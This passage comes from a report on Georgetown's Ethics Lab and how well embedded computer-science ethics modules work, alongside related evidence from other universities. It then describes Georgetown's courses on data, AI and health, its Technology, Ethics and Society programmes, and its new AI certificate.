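Student feedback from the first year was favourable, and students asked for more frequent chances to discuss social impact and responsibility. Essick told Ethics Lab that "every semester, it's been better", and Patterson noticed students connecting the questions to their internships. Such feedback is useful for revising exercises but is weaker evidence of learning, because students can enjoy a discussion without reasoning any better afterwards.

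The Lab sent both Inclusive HCI and Networked Systems to teachers elsewhere. It says computer science faculty at Wellesley College and Prairie View A&M University gave positive feedback and suggestions. Positive feedback from teachers at both a women's liberal arts college in Massachusetts and a historically Black public university in Texas is encouraging, but the Lab published only their general verdict, with no student numbers or results.

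Ethics Lab does not appear to have published any before-and-after or comparison study of its modules. The computing faculty could have made a comparison, for example by giving the final exam's ethics question to a class that had not had the sessions.

### Measured results elsewhere

Other universities have done such studies. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive results from modules at Northeastern University, which was also funded through Mozilla's programme. The paper notes that embedded ethics has become popular faster than evidence for it has accumulated.

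*Embedded Ethics in CS* (Farghally, Seyam and Ellis, 2025) reports surveys of students in three Virginia Tech courses at the beginning and end of spring 2024. In the two data structures courses, students wrote about ethical problems connected to the technical material. For example, after learning about priority queues, which decide what a program deals with first, they read about discrimination in queues for organ donation. In the third, a final-year course, teams had to identify and address ethical problems in software they were building.

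In the first course, 444 of 570 students completed both surveys, as did 121 of 146 in the second and 38 of 39 in the third. In both data structures courses, students became significantly more confident that they knew how ethical issues might arise in their careers, could reason about them, and could defend a position. In the final-year course, only students' confidence that they knew how such issues might arise rose significantly. Farghally and colleagues suggest this was because the small class made changes harder to detect and because these students had already taken a separate ethics course.

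The Virginia Tech study had no control group, so some of the gain may reflect students maturing over the semester or giving the answers they thought their teachers wanted. Students also rated their own confidence, which can rise without any improvement in judgement. Even so, the results are more informative than Georgetown's, partly because they include the disappointing finding that only half the students in each data structures course wanted similar assignments in other courses.

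The University of Toronto has gone further by using a comparison group. In its first study, students in one programming course had two modules on contact tracing, which Essick's classes also covered. Somerset, in *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, records that the comparison group came from a different programming course without the modules. University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* reports significant gains in students' interest in ethics and technology, and in their confidence in identifying, raising and discussing ethical issues. The comparison helps rule out changes that would have happened that semester without the modules, although the students in the two courses may have differed from the start.

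*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of a second Toronto study, which looked at students who had modules in several courses. More modules in the same semester did not increase students' confidence further. Their confidence fell between semesters, but a module in a later semester brought it back up. This suggests that a department with a limited budget should spread its sessions over a degree. Essick and the Lab, by contrast, put four into one semester. But the Toronto result concerns confidence, and four sessions on different subjects could still teach more than one session would, even if students feel no more capable afterwards.

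Georgetown's modules are similar enough to Toronto's to make some gain in confidence plausible, but they also differ in ways that could matter. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*, a typical Toronto module includes preparation, two hours of class time and graded work. Georgetown's instructors graded the ethics homework only for completion.

It is harder to establish whether any of this changes what graduates do. A third Toronto study of students' internships and other work experience found signs that the modules had helped them recognise and handle ethical issues there. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about how they decide where to apply for work. All came from institutions that taught AI ethics in some form. Respondents ranked six factors by how much they mattered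 in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. Many said they could not be selective in a poor job market.

The survey had no comparison group without ethics teaching, and its sample was small and self-selected, so it does not show that such teaching fails. But it gives some support to the Georgetown student who objected in class that an entry-level programmer has little power to act responsibly. A module can help someone recognise a problem without making it easier for them to turn down the job.

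### The host professor's time

A module requires a professor's invitation, and time is one reason professors do not offer one. Doore and colleagues cite interviews with computer science faculty and department chairs showing that teachers often leave ethics out because they lack expertise or suitable materials, or believe they lack time.

Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, answers the objection for one of the most crowded parts of the curriculum, the mathematical theory of what computers can and cannot do. Dougherty proposes a discussion of ten to fifteen minutes after the proof of a major theorem. For example, after proving that no program can check every other program for a given kind of behaviour, a class could discuss which companies' claims about automated checking go too far. Another proposal is to add a short written commentary to a problem students are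 already solving, which takes no class time. Neither exercise requires a philosopher to be present. Dougherty points out that other busy courses already include ethics, but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether such exercises in theory courses affect students' reasoning in later courses.

Short formats like these ease pressure on the timetable more than they reduce the teacher's workload, since someone still has to choose a good question and read the commentaries. They would also lose much of what is distinctive about Georgetown's exercises, because students cannot draw a hiring system, argue about it and redraw it in ten minutes.

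Universities can instead pay for help and gradually need less of it. Harvard has tested what the Mozilla Foundation calls a "co-piloting approach", in which computing instructors lead well-developed modules with help from a postdoctoral fellow. Northeastern made two permanent hires to keep its modules going. The Massive Data Institute pilot avoided the syllabus problem by using meetings the scholars already had.

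But the pilot still needed Singh, who also hosted the exercises in both data courses, and Essick hosted those in Advanced Programming for three successive semesters. Much of what the Lab has reported about its later embedded work therefore depends on two unusually willing professors. To reach every student, a department would have to make the sessions part of the course, so that they continued when someone else taught it.

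## Full courses on data, AI and health, and their place in Georgetown's degrees

Ethics Lab can teach its own courses without an invitation from another professor, but it needs students to choose them. Georgetown's general requirements help because every undergraduate in the College of Arts & Sciences takes two philosophy courses, one in ethics and one in general philosophy. Any philosophy course numbered 2000 to 2499 can count as the ethics course, and the Lab's main technology courses are all in that range.

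Under Georgetown's current bulletin, though, the order of courses matters. A student who starts with Introduction to Philosophy can finish the requirement with Data Ethics, but one who starts with Introduction to Ethics must take general philosophy next, so a course on AI would not count toward the requirement.

The courses usually meet twice a week for 75 minutes in the Lab's room in Healy Hall. They total about 35 hours over roughly fourteen weeks, compared with perhaps one hour for a module.

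### The main courses

Ethics Lab has offered two quite different versions of Data Ethics. According to Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Fall '22 Course Offerings* (2022), students in Joel de Lara's fall 2022 version considered what kind of evidence data provide and when to rely on them in ethical and political decisions. They drew on political philosophy, critical race theory, feminist philosophy and social epistemology, which studies how people gain knowledge from one another. The cases were mostly American and concerned climate change, race and indigeneity, and gender and sexuality. The course also covered the problem that even carefully produced data may not persuade people in a "post-truth" political climate.

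Alicia Patterson's spring 2023 version was about privacy. Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Spring '23 Course Offerings* uses examples such as an Uber ride, a search history and a recent arrest on a minor charge. Students discussed what governments, parents and employers should be able to learn from such records, and whether Georgetown should read their emails. Kate Wojtkiewicz taught the course with the same description in spring 2024.

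In the privacy version, the main question about the arrest is who may see the record, while a student in de Lara's version would also have to ask what the record is evidence of. Arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on where people break the law. A student could take either version and miss much of what the other covers.

Georgetown's philosophy department offered Ethical Challenges of AI under Mark MacCarthy in spring 2020 and Jason Farr in spring 2021, according to the Kennedy Institute of Ethics' *Past Courses Approved for Philosophy & Bioethics Minor*. The Lab called the course new when Farr taught it under the same title and number in fall 2022.

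The 2022 description centres on what it will mean to flourish as a human being once people have brought AI into their lives, "indeed, into our bodies and minds". The harms it lists are inequality, privacy violations and concentrations of power, all social problems that people could already see. Much of the rest describes how students would practise philosophy, by questioning their own assumptions, reconstructing philosophers' arguments charitably and writing arguments of their own.

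By fall 2024, when Minji Jang taught the course, the Lab had replaced this with a long list of problems. Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Fall '24 Course Offerings* (2024) includes whether to entrust decisions about credit, criminal justice and jobs to algorithms that nobody can explain, and whether AI weapons should choose their targets. It also covers robot carers, machine consciousness, and whether it is permissible to aim for superintelligent systems that could endanger humanity.

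The newer questions are more specific, and some are easy to confuse. The Lab asks whether diagnostic software can be responsible for a diagnosis, and also whether AI systems might deserve protection. A newborn deserves protection but is not responsible for anything. So a student who concludes that software cannot be blamed for a mistake has not settled whether it deserves protection.

The change also had drawbacks. It removed privacy and concentrated power from the list of topics, along with the promise of practice in reconstructing arguments. A class that covers weapons, carers, consciousness and superintelligence in one semester cannot spend long on any of them. However, a course description is only a loose guide to what instructors teach. Shannon Brick taught the course twice in 2023 under the 2022 wording and may well have taught it differently from Farr.

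Ethics of AI and Health first appeared in Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Fall '23 Course Offerings* (2023), with no teacher listed. At about that time, the Lab was advertising for a philosopher to work on AI and health. De Lara has taught the course since spring 2024. He covers physical, mental, sexual and social health, with readings from bioethics, political philosophy, and feminist and critical race theory. The Lab particularly encourages pre-medical students to enrol.

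The course description says machine learning can diagnose some illnesses more accurately than a doctor can, and lists algorithmic bias among the dangers. The same tool can be both more accurate and biased. Suppose doctors diagnose 90% of all patients correctly, while a tool correctly diagnoses 95% of patients in a large group and 70% in a smaller group that makes up a tenth of the total. The tool is right 92.5% of the time overall, so it beats the doctors on average while serving the smaller group much worse. Whether a hospital should adopt it is an ethical question, and comparing averages is not enough to settle it.

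Social Media and Democracy combines philosophy with design more explicitly than the other courses. In fall 2023, Wojtkiewicz used theories of democracy from political philosophy and work in epistemology on how people share knowledge and how prejudice, polarisation and echo chambers hinder this. The course also used the design concept of an affordance, which is something a product makes possible or easy to do. For example, a "share" button beside a headline makes it easy to pass on an article without reading it.

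The button may do little damage if democracy is valuable because it gives everyone an equal vote, but it is a more serious problem on theories in which democracy depends on citizens reasoning together. Ethics Lab reported that when Farr taught the course earlier, his students worked on how to design for civil disagreement.

Introduction to Technology, Ethics, and Society is the broadest of the five, and the Lab offers it with the TES programmes. Farr taught an introductory course of this kind before the programmes opened, and Brick taught it in 2024. Its questions include who should be accountable for reducing bias, who may collect large amounts of personal data, and what explanation people are owed when an opaque system makes a decision about them. The readings come from philosophy, computer science and related fields. The course overlaps with Data Ethics on privacy and with the newer version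 of Ethical Challenges of AI on opaque systems, which is reasonable for an introduction if the later courses go further.

The Lab has also taught smaller, design-based courses. In fall 2022, Patterson and Julie Sayo taught Design Justice & Technology, which covered visual design techniques alongside critical theory. Students considered who benefits from a technology and what responsibilities designers have. That same semester, Jonathan Healey and Sydney Luken taught Drawing Sociotechnical Systems, a seven-week, one-credit studio in which students used doodles, diagrams and maps to understand how people and their tools shape one another.

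### Assignments and "Ethics in Action"

All the Lab's courses include creative exercises during the semester and team-based "Ethics in Action" projects as ways of "moving theory to practice", according to Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Courses*. The page does not describe any of the projects.

The name suggests that teams apply ethical ideas to a practical problem. It doesn't indicate how long they work on it, how much it counts toward the grade, or whether outside critics judge the results, as juries did in the Lab's early bioethics studios. The Lab does not appear to have published a syllabus for any of the five main courses. A teacher who wanted to copy one would have a list of questions and traditions but no reading list. The Lab has published much more about students' work in its computer science modules than in these courses.

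### Who has taught them

Most of the dates below come from the Lab's announcements and the Kennedy Institute's lists, and the information on Farr's introductory course comes from The Hoya. The table is probably incomplete, especially for the years before 2022.

| Course | Known offerings since 2020 |
|---|---|
| Data Ethics | Fall 2022 (de Lara); spring 2023 (Patterson); spring 2024 (Wojtkiewicz) |
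| Ethical Challenges of AI | Spring 2020 (MacCarthy); spring 2021 and fall 2022 (Farr); spring and fall 2023 (Brick); fall 2024 (Jang); spring 2026 (MacCarthy) |
| Ethics of AI and Health | Fall 2023 (announced, no named teacher); spring and fall 2024, spring 2025, spring 2026 and a later 2026 term (de Lara) |
| Social Media and Democracy | Spring and fall 2023 (Wojtkiewicz) |
| Introduction to Technology, Ethics, and Society | Spring 2022 (Farr); spring and fall 2024 (Brick) |

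For 2025 and 2026, the evidence comes from lists of courses that count towards the Kennedy Institute of Ethics' bioethics minor. Some dates are missing from the archived lists, but their order indicates that de Lara's AI and Health was listed for spring 2025 and no AI course was listed for fall 2025. In spring 2026 he taught it again, along with a newer course, Ethics of AI & Vulnerable Populations. The institute also lists AI and Health for a later term, together with AI Ethics & Health Equity, which shares a course number with the course on vulnerable populations. That list is headed "Summer 2026", but it has far too many courses for a typical summer and looks like a fall schedule.

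MacCarthy taught Ethical Challenges of AI again in spring 2026. He is not on the Lab's January 2026 staff list, so a course that the Lab promoted as its own in 2024 now has a teacher from outside the team. Farr is on the staff list, but all his courses on the 2026 lists are about the environment. De Lara is the only current member of the Lab whom the Institute lists as teaching a course on AI. The lists are poor evidence of whether Data Ethics, Social Media and Democracy or the introductory course ran, because these may have run without counting towards a bioethics minor.

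### The major, the minor and the concentration

Georgetown's three undergraduate TES programmes opened in fall 2022. All of them require the introductory course, and the other four main courses are options.

| Programme | Who can take it | Place of the other four courses |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Science, Ethics, and Society (CSES) major | Students who want a computing degree with ethics, law and policy | One can meet the digital ethics requirement |
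| TES minor | Undergraduates in the College and the schools of foreign service, nursing and health, and business | One can meet the digital ethics requirement |
| TES concentration | Students in the two ordinary computer science majors | One can fill a slot that is also open to law and policy courses |

Georgetown University's *Computer Science*, the department's bulletin entry, lists fourteen courses for the CSES major. Seven are in computing and one is in probability and statistics. The other six are the introduction, a digital ethics course, a law or policy course, two TES electives and a project-based senior capstone, although a student can replace one of the electives with a computing course. Ethics and policy have a large share of the major compared with the ordinary A.B. in computer science, which requires thirteen courses, none of them about ethics.

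Unlike the ordinary majors, CSES does not require Advanced Programming, where Ray Essick hosted the Lab's modules. Its students can take the course as an elective, but they could also graduate without working through an exercise like the hiring diagram in a programming class. The bulletin calls integrating ethics into computing work a key commitment of the major, which leaves much of that integration to the capstone.

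The minor requires 18 credits, or six courses: the introduction, one digital ethics course, one law or policy course and three electives. The current bulletin entry, Georgetown University's *Technology, Ethics & Society Minor*, lists History of Ethics (PHIL 2204) as a digital ethics option. An earlier version listed PHIL 2104, which Georgetown's page on the major calls Ethics of Technology. The one-digit difference looks like a mistake, so a student planning to use either course may want to ask first whether it counts.

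The concentration adds only three courses to an ordinary computer science major. The second can be in law or policy, so a student can complete the concentration with only one philosophy course on technology, the introduction.

Design Justice & Technology counted as a TES elective in fall 2022 but is not on the programme's current list. That list is not exhaustive, and students can ask the programme's directors to approve other courses.

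### How the programmes began

Georgetown has given more than one account of TES's origins. The Hoya (2022) traced it to the university's Tech & Society Initiative, founded in 2019, in which students, fellows and professors work together on ethics and policy. Meg Leta Jones, who sat on the initiative's steering committee and helped design the programmes, said they came partly from student demand. According to the article, Ethics Lab also had a role in the preparations, which included asking students, parents and alumni how they might want to take part. The Lab's student fellows discussed ideas for the major and minor at a meeting they called a "Bad Idea Lounge".

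Georgetown University's fundraising report *Technology, Ethics, and Society Program* says the programme launched "thanks to a $500,000 gift" from an anonymous alumnus who was a Silicon Valley executive. A report to donors has reason to emphasise gifts, but this account is compatible with Jones's, which covers who designed the programmes and why they expected students to come. The gift explains how Georgetown could afford to start when it did.

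The Lab's Mozilla-funded work with the computer science department is a third possible origin. It began three years before TES opened and gave philosophers and computer scientists practice in teaching together, which the new major needed. The evidence for this link is only timing and personnel, though. On its news page, the Lab mentions both the Mozilla exercise and the students' discussion of the major but doesn't say that one led to the other. The grant probably made the major easier to build, but there is better evidence that the initiative helped design it and the donor helped pay for it.

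The TES programmes have 80 students, according to the 2026 fundraising report. That is far fewer than the hundreds the Lab reached through modules, but each TES student must take at least one full course on technology and ethics.

### The Center for Digital Ethics

The Lab now shares this field with a larger organisation, the Center for Digital Ethics, which Georgetown established in 2022 as a research hub for scholars in computer science, law, data science, the social sciences and the humanities. The Center has locations on the main campus and at the law school. Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, came to Georgetown in July 2022 as its first chair in Technology, Ethics, and Society, and became the Center's director in 2023, according to Georgetown University's *Leading the conversation on technology, ethics, and society*. An undated profile by the Quello Center at Michigan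 State University also lists her as director of the undergraduate TES programme.

The Center is therefore connected to the degrees mainly through its director, and the Lab through its courses and former staff. Brick, the clearest example, was a postdoctoral fellow at the Lab in 2023, had become an assistant professor in TES by spring 2024, and is now the programme's associate director, as Georgetown University's *About TES* shows. Her move makes the introductory course more secure than it would be under a team that depends on gifts, but it also means the Lab no longer controls the one course that every TES student has to take.

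### The AI certificate

In fall 2026, the College of Arts & Sciences opened a certificate in artificial intelligence. It takes nine credits, half as many as the TES minor, and only students in the College can earn it. They take one course in each of three areas: "The Problem of AI," on ethical, social and political questions; "The Science of AI," on how the systems work; and "The Applications of AI," on their use in particular fields. DeNardis teaches the flagship course in the first area. Its name plays on The Problem of God, a Georgetown theology course, as the College's dean explained in Georgetown University's *How the College of Arts & Sciences Is Approaching AI Ethically and Responsibly*.

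Sue Lorenson, the vice dean for undergraduate education in the College, defended the three-part structure to The Hoya. She argued that students who take only an ethics course may not know enough about the technology to evaluate the claims they are criticising, while those who take only the science may never learn to ask whether anyone should build the system at all. The first half of that argument applies to the Lab's own courses, which have many students with no background in computing. Someone deciding whether to trust an unexplained credit decision, for example, needs to know whether the lender could explain it with more effort or whether the method makes it very hard to explain well. The CSES major addresses this problem more thoroughly than the certificate, but far fewer students take it than might take three courses.

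Ethical Challenges of AI and Ethics of AI and Health both fit the first area closely. Instructors have to propose their courses for the certificate, and the College tags the approved ones in the schedule of classes, so a student should look for the first area's code, AIPR, before enrolling. Georgetown University also lets certificate courses count towards majors, minors and general requirements. If Ethical Challenges of AI has the tag, a student in the TES minor who started with Introduction to Philosophy could use it to meet her ethics requirement and the minor's digital ethics requirement, and to complete a third of the certificate.
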